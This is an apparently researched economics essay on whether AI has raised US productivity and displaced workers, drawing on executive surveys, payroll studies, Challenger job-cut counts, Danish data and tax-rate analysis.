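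This is a reason to doubt that 180 percent more coding has made consumers much better off. But the marketplaces leave out software that companies write for their own use. A better stock-control system, for example, would lower a company's costs without adding to downloads. Counting releases may also understate the gain if each release now contains more. A 30 percent rise in releases per developer is already large for tools that cost a small fraction of a developer's pay.

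### What executives saw at their own firms

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69 percent of the firms used AI, about nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected employment or productivity over the previous three years. NBER's summary of the survey, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), reports an average productivity gain of 0.29 percent.

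Light use explains much of this. American employees in a related survey used AI for about 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5 percent of a 40-hour week. If AI raised their output during that time by half, their total output would rise by a little over 2 percent. The firm would gain less if they spent some of the saved time on longer breaks or needless polishing of documents.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American financial executives at almost the same time and got higher numbers.

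| | Yotzov and colleagues | Baslandze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with AI | 69% use it | 59% invested in it in 2025 |
| Labour productivity so far | +0.29% over three years | +1.8% in 2025 as reported, +0.6% as calculated |
| Labour productivity expected | +1.4% over three years | +3.0% in 2026 as reported, +1.8% as calculated |
| Employment expected | −0.7% over three years | −0.4% in 2026, after weighting to match the economy |

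Some of the difference comes from who answered. American executives in the larger survey also expected larger effects than average, predicting that AI would raise productivity by 2.3 percent and cut employment by 1.2 percent over three years. Some also comes from how the answers were recorded. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives to choose a range and then used its midpoint, so an answer of "1 to 5%" counted as a gain of 3 percent. The typical answer was the same in both surveys, since at least half of the financial executives also reported no gain in 2025.

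The smaller survey produced two estimates of AI's effect on productivity in 2025. Executives reported a 1.8 percent gain when asked about output per worker. Baslandze and colleagues calculated a gain of 0.6 percent by subtracting the same executives' estimates of how AI had changed employment from their estimates of how it had changed revenue. By this measure, two-thirds of the gain executives reported did not appear in sales.

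Baslandze and colleagues think sales are probably lagging behind, and that some improvements in quality don't bring in revenue straight away. They point out that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same size as the gain calculated from their forecasts of revenue and jobs in 2026. This would fit a one-year delay, but the same executives supplied both numbers and may have been optimistic both times. A firm that raises its prices would also look more productive by the calculated measure.

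Neither survey shows so-so automation at most firms, since the executives mostly reported that AI had changed neither jobs nor output. Their forecasts don't fit it either. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect to produce 0.8 percent more with 0.7 percent fewer people. If wages are 60 percent of income, the pay for those jobs is about 0.4 percent of output, so the expected rise in output is worth about twice as much as the labour saved. This would be so-so automation only if the AI cost nearly as much as the extra output and saved wages combined.

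The executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues rated improving production efficiency as a more important reason for using AI than reducing labour costs, with average scores of 2.9 and 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Revenue gains were largest at firms that used AI to develop products or reach customers. But large companies were more interested in cutting labour costs, and expected AI to reduce their headcount by 0.7 percent in 2026.

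Employees in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, unlike the executives, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent over three years. Executives decide how many people to hire, so their forecast is probably the better guide to jobs. But they are no better placed than their staff to know how well the tools work, since they used AI for only about an hour and a half a week.

Company accounts from later in 2026 don't yet show a broad improvement. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that profit margins and revenue per worker were flat in the S&P 500 excluding its seven largest technology companies, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). This is evidence against large gains in firms that use AI rather than sell it. It is weaker evidence against moderate gains, because competition can force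 firms to pass savings on to customers through lower prices, which hold down both revenue and margins.

### Output per hour in the United States

US labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from a first estimate of 3.6 percent, according to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026). It grew by 2.4 percent over the year to that quarter. The year-on-year figure is the better one to use because quarterly growth is volatile and annualising it magnifies the swings. Firms added only 63,000 jobs a month in the quarter while GDP grew quickly.

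Productivity figures depend on estimates of hours worked as well as output. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth over the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent a year. A large part of the revision came from new data that lowered the estimates of hours worked in 2024 and 2025, while the estimates of output stayed the same.

Faster growth in labour productivity doesn't show that total factor productivity (TFP) has accelerated. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve researchers attribute much of the recent improvement to higher investment and heavier use of equipment and labour. A warehouse ships more per hour of work when it is busy all day than when it is half idle, even if nothing else about it has changed.

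The AI boom could lift output per hour for a while because the extra demand keeps firms busy, even those that never use AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that data centre construction had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent when combined with the accompanying rise in share prices. The effect is small because the United States imports most of the equipment. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks AI tools have also begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

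In July, Furman roughly estimated that AI tools had added half a percentage point to labour productivity in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article from the Chinese financial outlet Yicai. Labour productivity grew by an average of 2.1 percent a year over that period, or about 14 percent altogether, so AI would account for roughly a thirtieth of the growth. In the same article, INSEAD economist Ilian Mihov was more pessimistic, calculating that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity (TFP) and that TFP fell in early 2026. The strong third quarter came later and may change that result.

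Federal Reserve economists reached a view close to Furman's. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They expect large effects later.

The strongest evidence that AI has raised productivity comes from a few industries. Eric Basmajian of EPB Research grouped information, professional services and finance, which are generally considered the heaviest users of AI. *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that output per worker in this group has grown by about 5 percent a year since the end of 2022, compared with 2.2 percent before. In the rest of the private economy, annual growth rose only from 0.9 to 1.4 percent.

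The three industries produce about a quarter of private output. If AI caused their whole acceleration, it has added about 0.7 percentage points a year to private-sector productivity, far more than Furman's half a point since 2019. This assumption is generous. A Financial Times analysis described by Human Resources Director puts the turn in 2022, when interest rates rose and technology companies stopped hiring. Some of these firms may have been cutting staff they had hired unnecessarily during the pandemic.

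Payrolls in the information industry, which includes software and telecoms, fell by 10 percent between late 2022 and mid-2026, while output rose by 35 percent. Output per job therefore rose by half. If output had stayed flat, the job losses would have raised output per job by only 11 percent. Whatever caused this growth, it doesn't look like so-so automation. But part of the growth comes from selling AI instead of using it. Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output.

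In October 2026, Goldman Sachs economists looked at a wider set of industries and found weaker employment growth and higher unemployment in the non-manufacturing industries that rely more on AI. The shortfall in jobs is small so far. Employment in the most exposed industries was about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, roughly as many jobs as AI-related construction added. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the shortfall.

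Nicholas Bloom of Stanford, who also worked on *Firm Data on AI*, credits remote work instead. He told Fortune (2026) that productivity growth picked up after 2020, just when people began working from home. In *Remote Work's Growth Gift*, Bloom (2024) argues that working from home, which settled at about five times its pre-pandemic level, saves commuting time, brings more people into the workforce and makes it easier to start a business.

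Remote work fits the timing of the productivity rise before 2023 better than generative AI does, but it is a less convincing explanation for 2026. A one-time move to working from home should raise productivity once, and growth should then slow again unless the benefits are still spreading. Saved commuting time also doesn't count as working time, so it raises output per recorded hour only if people become more effective or do unrecorded work in some of that time. Remote work spread in Britain and Canada too, yet the Financial Times analysis found barely any productivity rise there. That is a problem for the AI explanation too, because British and Canadian firms can buy the same models.

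### Acemoglu's forecast

In 2024 Acemoglu predicted that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI could profitably take on or assist with in that time, about 4.6 percent, by the average saving on that work, about 14.4 percent of its cost. If AI could profitably take on or assist with 10 percent of the work at a saving of 25 percent, the same calculation would give 2.5 percent.

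Other economists were more optimistic from the start. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, cited by Baslandze and colleagues, used a similar method and got estimates of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year.

The forecast now looks too low. Baslandze and colleagues' survey implies a TFP gain of about 0.5 percent in 2025 alone, and 1.5 percent more in 2026 if the executives' expectations are right. These figures come from revenue and personal judgment, so they aren't conclusive, and Furman's estimate for labour productivity would still fit under the limit. But the forecast relied on experiments with early chatbots and writing assistants. In Demirer and colleagues' study, autocomplete raised coding activity by about 40 percent, and the agents that followed brought the total increase to 180 percent. AI can now do a wider range of work than it could in 2024, and it saves more on each task.

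### The productivity J-curve

The main alternative to the so-so reading is that good technology can look disappointing at first. Firms have to train people, reorganise their work and clean up their data before they get much from it. Statisticians count the hours spent on this as an input, but mostly don't count the better procedures and skills it produces as output. Measured productivity therefore follows a J-shaped curve, dipping at first and then rising steeply once the new procedures start to raise output.

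The table compares two firms that each begin with 100 workers and 100 units of output. One replaces ten workers with software that costs as much as 9.5 of them. The other has ten workers spend a year redesigning how everyone works.

| | Workers | Output | Output per worker | Measured output relative to all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms at the start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| So-so automation, every year afterwards | 90 | 100 | 111 | 100.5 |
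| Reorganisation, first year | 100 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Reorganisation, later years | 100 | 115 | 115 | 115 |

Anyone who looked only at output per worker in the first year would pick the wrong firm. The later figure of 115 is somewhat too high because it leaves out the cost of the procedures, whereas the earlier 90 was too low. If upkeep and interest on the first year's work cost as much as two workers, the true gain in TFP is about 13 percent.

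Computers followed roughly this course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth rose sharply in the late 1990s. He et al. cite research showing that firms' spending on computers paid off only when they also reorganised work and taught employees new skills.

In the Yicai article, Furman describes something similar with AI. Some firms have hired many people to work out how to use it but have no results yet, so their productivity has fallen. He says most firms haven't really started, and perhaps a tenth have already made large gains. That last group includes his and his colleagues' company, which took ten months to reach its target.

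The J-curve can be used to excuse any disappointing technology for years. It also requires firms to be making a large hidden investment, and many don't appear to be. The median firm in Baslandze and colleagues' survey had 118 employees and expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026, or about $300 per employee. Staff time spent on learning and reorganising would add to that, but nobody knows by how much. A large hidden investment is more plausible at large firms, which planned to spend about 31 percent of their AI budgets on developing their own systems.

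### What would tell the two apart?

The most useful data would follow the same firms for several years and record output, prices, hours worked and all spending on AI. At firms with so-so automation, hours should fall soon after adoption, while output and TFP hardly change, even later. At firms on a J-curve, hours should hold steady or rise at first, and TFP should fall before it rises. A firm that has already cut its staff and spends nothing on training or new procedures has little reason to expect productivity to rise later.

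Researchers would also need to know how many hours employees spend reorganising work. Surveys could ask about this as they already do about hours spent using AI. If the firms that spent the most hours on it in 2025 have the largest gains in 2027, that would support the J-curve. An easier test is to ask the executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues again. They expected AI to raise revenue per worker by 1.8 percent in 2026, and their firms' accounts will soon show whether sales grew as they had hoped.

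Better models complicate all of these tests, because they could produce late gains even if no firm had reorganised anything. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that improved algorithms alone make models three times more efficient each year. The executives surveyed in late 2025 were describing the previous three years, which began with the first version of ChatGPT, and they most often mentioned using AI to generate text. The newest model in He and colleagues' study came out in February 2026, and newer ones had replaced it well before the end of the year.

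He and colleagues tried to separate the effects of new models and practice. Developers who had used AI more had larger gains, but AI users' lead over non-users did not grow after any of three major model releases. The estimates are imprecise because only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release. A better study would compare firms that switched to the same model in the same month to see whether those that had already reorganised their work gained more.

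## Are the job cuts blamed on AI real displacement?

Some of the job cuts blamed on AI are probably real displacement, but employers' announcements can't show how many. American employers blamed AI for about 142,000 planned job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026. That total includes jobs that AI has taken over, jobs that firms expect it to take over, jobs they cut to pay for AI, and jobs they would have cut anyway. Payroll records are better evidence. They show employment of young people falling behind in work that AI can do, mainly because firms hire fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused.

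### Four kinds of cut

| What the firm is doing | Who does the work afterwards? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to do the tasks | The AI, perhaps with supervision | Twelve nursing jobs at a New York hospital system, according to the nurses' union |
| Cutting jobs because it expects AI to do the tasks later | Remaining staff, until the AI can | Procter & Gamble's plan for 2030 |
| Cutting its wage bill to free money for AI | Remaining staff, or nobody | Amazon |
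| Cutting jobs for ordinary reasons and mentioning AI | Remaining staff, or nobody | A company that hired too many people during the pandemic |

A firm has automated a job only if a machine now does the work. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 positions in utilisation review, the job of checking whether patients' treatment is necessary. It had adopted software from Datavant, and the nurses' union said AI was replacing its members. Hospital leaders called that "misleading". Outsiders can't easily tell whether the software now does the work, even in a case involving only 12 jobs.

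Procter & Gamble said in November that it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. The plan relies on a forecast of what automation will be able to do. If the machines perform worse than the company hopes, it will have to keep more people or accept worse results.

Amazon announced 30,000 job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026. Its capital spending rose from $53 billion in 2023 to $133 billion in 2025, and its chief executive promised up to $200 billion for 2026, as Fortune (2026) reports. If each job cost $200,000 a year, the cuts would save $6 billion a year, about a tenth of the planned increase in spending for 2026. Cuts like these might help pay for data centres, but they don't mean that AI now does the work.

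Fortune also quotes a sceptic who calls AI "an excuse for the inevitable". An overstaffed company has to cut jobs whether or not it uses AI, and mentioning AI in the announcement doesn't change who does the work. One announcement can combine several of these motives, and the company may not know how many jobs it cut for each.

### How Challenger counts AI job cuts

The most widely reported figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Every month it counts the job cuts US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason given. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) came out in October, but the number in its title covers only January to July. Those cuts made up 24 percent of all cuts announced in that period and were more than double the 54,836 blamed on AI in all of 2025.

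By the end of November, employers had blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The total since Challenger began tracking AI as a separate reason in 2023 was 214,218.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July 2026 Challenger Report* (2026) explains how the firm classified two difficult cases. Visa linked its 7 percent workforce reduction to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, so Challenger counted all those jobs as AI cuts. It put the job cuts affecting 12 nurses at Montefiore under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" because the hospital had not said what software was involved.

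That second category had 20,219 cuts in 2025 but only the 12 nurses in the first seven months of 2026. Companies seem to have become more willing to name AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says their messaging has swung "from hedging to aggressively citing it". Together, the two categories still had 50 percent more cuts in January to July 2026 than in all of 2025, but part of the reported doubling comes from a change in wording.

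The monthly totals also vary widely. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 cuts in May, about 8,700 in August, September and October combined, and 20,992 in November. AI's ability to do people's work can't have fallen and then risen that sharply. The totals mostly reflect when a few large companies announced their plans.

A large part of November's AI total may be one company's plan for the rest of the decade, because Challenger counts a multi-year reduction in full when it is announced. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790 cuts across all industries, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. In Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Andy Challenger said that consumer products makers and insurers were now linking AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done".

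### Why official labour data may not match

Announced job cuts don't always put people out of work. According to CME Group (2026), they can include vacancies that a company decides not to fill and positions it had only planned to create, and some cuts never happen. Companies can also reach their target by not replacing people who leave. But CME Group notes that the count of announced cuts misses jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a long period.

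The 142,393 cuts are also a small share of the economy's roughly 160 million jobs, less than a tenth of one percent. In May, the record month for AI cuts, the United States added 172,000 jobs, according to Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026). But the official figure is jobs gained minus jobs lost, so even if AI had displaced all 38,579 people whose cuts were blamed on it that month, hiring elsewhere could have hidden the losses.

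Total announced cuts fell by 41 percent in the first eleven months of 2026. Much of the drop was because the federal government had cut so many jobs in 2025, but cuts outside government also fell by more than a fifth. Over the same months, cuts blamed on AI rose by 160 percent. If AI had simply added to the usual number of layoffs, the total should have gone up. Either cuts for other reasons became much less common, or companies now blame AI for some cuts they would once have called restructuring.

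### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to look for declines in employment that layoff announcements would not mention. The records cover 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month at firms that stayed in the data throughout. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do or assist with. Software development and customer service are among the more exposed occupations.

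The first version, from August 2025, reported a 13 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, after adjusting for events that affected whole firms. The August 2026 update adds another year of data and uses a simpler comparison. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other three. By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

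Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

The gap comes from weaker hiring rather than more dismissals of young people. Since 2022, young people have become less likely to leave both exposed jobs and other jobs, but hiring has weakened more for exposed jobs. Most of the missing jobs would therefore never appear in Challenger's count of announced job cuts. The military-base shop that received a self-checkout machine when an employee retired is a similar case.

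The missing jobs could far outnumber the announced cuts. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups. If AI caused the whole gap, it removed at most about 1.2 percent of the jobs in the sample, which leans more toward exposed occupations than the country as a whole. The cuts that employers have blamed on AI since 2023 come to about 0.13 percent of American jobs.

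The clearest sign that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted conversations with Anthropic's Claude by whether the AI did a task or helped a person do it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percent lower in occupations where automation was one standard deviation more common, which is a typical difference between occupations. Use of AI to help people was not associated with lower employment among young workers, and was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40. They still describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

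The gap is much less clear in other data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed occupations lost about 13 points relative to the least exposed in the ADP sample, but only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey estimate isn't clearly different from zero, and its data end before the most recent part of the decline.

### Does the decline come from firms that use AI?

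Researchers in Denmark can link workers' use of AI directly to their pay and hours. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard studied 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, office clerks and teachers. They compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with similar ones that hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Their 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found no effect on average earnings or hours up to December 2024 and ruled out changes of more than 2 percent.

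The update also tests the American result. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not reduce it more, hire fewer people or dismiss more people than other workplaces did. Eighty-five percent of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other tasks, which helps explain how people can save time without their employer needing fewer hours.

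This is strong evidence that chatbots were not yet displacing many Danish workers by 2024. It is weaker evidence about the later period, when AI agents that complete whole tasks became much more capable and the American gap kept widening. The comparison may also miss some effects. About 40 percent of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, and a firm that has installed no AI can still stop hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work.

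American research on individual firms suggests otherwise. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, cite a study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of junior staff. Humlum and Vestergaard point out that such studies identify adopters from job advertisements for workers with AI skills, and these advertisements may not show who uses the tools.

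Meng and Chen checked the American pattern in public data. They compared the change in young people's employment in exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracted the same comparison for older workers. By this measure, young people's employment in exposed jobs had a relative fall of about 16 percent in government records organised by industry, which run to the end of 2025, and about 12 percent in a household survey up to September 2026. The survey result shrinks to 2 percent, with a wide margin of error, when every combination of occupation, state and month gets equal weight.

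Meng and Chen then applied the industry comparison to the periods around the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and found relative losses of about 15 and 18 percent. Generative AI can't have caused either. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, whereas this time their employment seems to have held up. The recent decline also took place while American unemployment stayed below 5 percent, so a recession can't explain it. But the comparison shows how readily young people's employment in these industries falls when firms become cautious about hiring.

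### Other causes that could look the same

Rising interest rates may have made firms cautious. Rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage spending that takes years to pay off, such as training a graduate. Experienced staff keep their jobs, while people looking for a first job find fewer openings. Jobs exposed to AI often require a degree, so people tend to enter them at 22 or later, and a general hiring freeze would hit the same age group as in the ADP study.

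Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the job losses by controlling for how strongly each occupation usually responds to them. With or without the control, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The control is based on pre-2020 data and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how higher rates affected office work. Meng and Chen could not rule out interest rates with their own measure. But the gap has continued to widen long after rates peaked, so rates are a less likely explanation for the last two years.

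Earlier over-hiring could also explain some of the decline. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others in the first months of the pandemic, when office work was much better protected than restaurant work. They had lost this advantage by November 2022. If firms were only correcting their earlier hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but exposed occupations fell about another 17 points. The result changes little without technology companies and hardly at all without computer occupations.

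A change in American tax law raised the immediate cost of employing software developers. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they spent the money. This may have contributed to the fall in software hiring, but it can't explain a similar pattern in occupations unrelated to software.

The role of trade in the layoffs is harder to test. Andy Challenger has named tariffs and the Iran war as causes of layoffs in 2026, according to CBS News (2026). Yet Challenger's count for January to July lists only 331 cuts under tariffs, against 90,075 under market and economic conditions. An importer that cuts jobs because tariffs raised its costs can truthfully attribute the cuts to economic conditions, cost-cutting or restructuring, and it can mention AI if it is also buying AI. Tariffs probably explain more of the announced layoffs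 than of the gap among young workers, because that gap opened before the tariff increases of 2025 and appears in office occupations that depend very little on imports.

Education weakens the AI result more than the other explanations do. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the 18-point fall shrinks to 9 points. In a second sample, it shrinks from 19 points to 6 and is no longer clearly different from zero. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared. But AI may also be best at the formal knowledge that colleges teach, in which case this comparison removes part of AI's own effect. Controlling for remote work, which can make it harder to train new staff, reduces the fall only from 18 points to 15.

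Brookings, a Washington think tank, reviewed a selection of this research and called claims of harm to particular groups premature. That judgment is too cautious about hiring in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, because none of the other explanations predicts a link between hiring and that kind of use. Caution is fair about the size of the effect, since AI could account for anything from most of the gap to a small part of it.

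### Jobs and productivity together

So-so automation displaces workers without raising productivity, so job losses alone don't show that it has happened. The table covers AI cases with at least some evidence on both job losses and productivity.

| | Productivity rose noticeably | Productivity rose little or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Workers lost tasks to AI | Klarna's customer service, by the company's own count; possibly the American information industry | So-so automation: possibly Alibaba's AI agent in 2024 |
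| Workers lost few tasks, if any | Technical support with an AI assistant; finance and skilled services, according to executives | Most firms in the surveys of executives |

Most executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had changed neither jobs nor productivity at their firms. These firms are not examples of so-so automation, because AI has not displaced anyone there. Counting them would make so-so automation look like the normal result of buying AI, when most of these firms have hardly automated anything.

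The information industry is in the table only as a possibility, because some of its job losses may be a correction of pandemic hiring.

Some important cases don't fit in the table because the studies don't show whether productivity rose where jobs were lost. Baslandze and colleagues find that routine clerical jobs are declining while demand for skilled technical staff rises. AI may well have taken over clerical tasks, but their survey doesn't measure how much cheaper or better the work has become. The ADP study doesn't measure output either. A firm that produces the same accounts with two trainees instead of four, and pays little for the AI, has gained a lot. It may have gained nothing if senior accountants now spend their evenings correcting the AI's mistakes, but the payroll records would look the same in both cases.

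The Danish study has a similar gap. Workers reported saving time, but Humlum and Vestergaard couldn't check whether output rose because they had no company accounts after 2022.

### How to tell that a firm gained little

Researchers would need to follow the work after the job cuts are announced. Suppose an insurer lays off 100 claims clerks. Each cost $60,000 a year, and the AI meant to replace them costs $1 million. A year later, the insurer has rehired 30 clerks and pays an outside contractor to do the work of another 50.

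| Per year | As announced | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of the 100 clerks | $6.0 million saved | $6.0 million saved |
| Cost of the AI | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Pay of 30 rehired clerks | – | $1.8 million |
| Contractor | – | $2.4 million |
| Net saving | $5.0 million | $0.8 million |

The AI did the work of 20 people, not 100. Those 20 had cost $1.2 million, so the AI saves $200,000, or a sixth of the pay it replaced. The insurer saves the other $600,000 by paying the contractor less than the clerks earned, which has nothing to do with automation. If wrong decisions on claims take up more than $200,000 worth of policyholders' and remaining staff's time, the AI has made the economy slightly less productive, although the insurer still reports a saving.

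A growing company may hire clerks again even if its AI works well, so researchers should compare the number of staff with the number of claims. If the company takes everyone back, as Commonwealth Bank offered to do, the displacement was temporary and the case is better described as a mistake. If it takes them back at lower pay, the workers have lost income even though their work was not automated.

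Spending on contractors and staffing agencies can show whether work has moved elsewhere. Overtime among the remaining staff is another sign, because they may be doing tasks that the AI was supposed to do. Quality is the hardest to judge from outside because it requires figures on errors, delays and complaints from before the change, which many companies don't collect. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data firm Lightcast, advises companies to name the problem they want AI to solve and choose their measures in advance, *Human Resources Director* reports. A company that did this could later show what the AI had achieved.

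At Montefiore, the useful figures would be the price of the software, the number of treatments that insurers refuse to pay for, and the hours that doctors and other nurses now spend on reviews. If refusals and hours stay the same and the software costs much less than 12 nurses, the hospital has automated the work productively. If doctors have taken over the reviews, the hospital has moved the work to higher-paid staff.

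## Why would firms cut staff before the gains arrive?

A firm can profit from replacing staff with a machine that adds almost nothing to the economy's output. The wage it saves may be higher than the worker could earn elsewhere, or customers may do the work for free. Taxes can also make workers artificially expensive compared with machines. Investors can press for a quick return on AI spending, and managers can overestimate a machine or buy it mainly to learn. A recent theory adds that competing firms automate too much because each firm's layoffs reduce the spending that the others depend on. The evidence for the tax explanation is much better than for the others.

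### Taxes on pay and on machines

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) puts the effective US tax rate on labour at 25.5 percent of what a firm spends on an employee. This combines payroll tax, income tax and the loss when employers pay in benefits, which workers value at only about 65 cents on the dollar. Including the public support that people give up when they work raises the rate to 33.5 percent.

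The tax rate on the return from investing in equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the tax reform of 2017. About half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s came from more generous depreciation rules, which govern how soon a firm can deduct a machine's price from its taxable profit. At a 21 percent tax rate, deducting a $100,000 machine saves a corporation $21,000 in total. If the deductions are spread over five years and interest is 5 percent, that saving is worth about $19,100 today, or $1,900 less than if the firm deducted the full price immediately.

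Firms' right to deduct the full price at once began to phase out in 2023, and by 2025 they could immediately deduct only 40 percent. A law passed that year permanently restored the full deduction. The table shows the effect on corporate investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025).

| Corporate investment | Tax rate before the 2025 law | Tax rate after it |
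|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Packaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |

Businesses that don't pay corporate tax, such as partnerships, now face a tax rate of −5.5 percent on software, a small subsidy. These estimates use a different method from Acemoglu and colleagues', so the two sets aren't strictly comparable. But the same law mostly kept existing income tax rates, so the gap between taxes on labor and taxes on machines has almost certainly widened.

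This gap can make a wasteful machine profitable. The supermarket's machines cost $76 an hour, or $19 for each $20-an-hour cashier they replace. Suppose $3 of the $19 is the investors' return, and a cashier who stops working values each free hour at exactly the hourly take-home pay.

| Per hour | Cashier | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the shop | $20.00 | $19.00 |
| Tax | $5.10 | $0.10 |
| Cost without the tax | $14.90 | $18.90 |

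The shop saves $1 by switching, but the government loses $5 in tax, so the country is $4 worse off. If the cashier finds another job at the same pay, the government gets its tax back and the country gains $1.10. So the machine is wasteful on average only if more than about a fifth of the people it displaces stop working.

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labour and 27 percent on capital. Labour gets the lower rate because other problems in the job market already keep employment too low. Moving to these rates from those of the 2010s would raise employment by 4 percent. People would gain the equivalent of only 0.38 percent more consumption, partly because they value the time that the extra work takes up.

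These figures are based on the assumption that savers respond to taxes about as strongly as workers do. In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Zwick called that assumption unusual and cited estimates of capital's response that are roughly ten times larger. If higher taxes drove most investment away, there would be little case for taxing equipment more heavily than pay. Another commenter, Lawrence Katz, added that capital can easily move abroad. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, denies that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labour. That position is easier to defend for capital as a whole, which includes commercial buildings still taxed at about 22 percent, than for the kinds used in automation.

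The 2025 law also lowered the total cost of using machines by much less than the tax rates suggest. The Congressional Research Service estimates that this cost fell by 2.5 percent for corporate equipment and 1.7 percent for software. Software's cost fell less because most of it comes from the software soon going out of date. Depreciation rules matter most for so-so machines, which cost about as much as the workers they replace. The supermarket would replace $80 worth of cashiers with a $30 machine even without the tax change, but it would buy an $81 machine only if a cut such as this one brought the cost down to $79.

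The new rules matter less for AI that firms rent by the month. A firm already deducts a subscription straight away, as it does wages, so the rules help it only if they lower the AI company's prices. Taxes on pay still favour AI over workers.

### What happened when machines became cheaper

When a tax break introduced in 2001 made machines cheaper through faster depreciation, the factories that gained most hired workers, so the machines did not simply replace people. Curtis, Garrett and colleagues (2021), in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand*, followed American manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011 and compared the third that benefited most from the tax break with the rest, which had been on a similar path beforehand.

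| By 2011 | Change relative to other plants |
|---|---|
| Capital | +7.8% |
| Employment | +9.5% |
| Production workers | +11.5% |
| Other workers | +8.1% |
| Average earnings | −2.7% |
| Productivity | No increase |

Average earnings fell because the plants hired more young and less educated workers. Curtis and colleagues attribute about 90 percent of the growth in production jobs to lower costs, which let the plants expand. The rest apparently came from hiring people to run the new machines.

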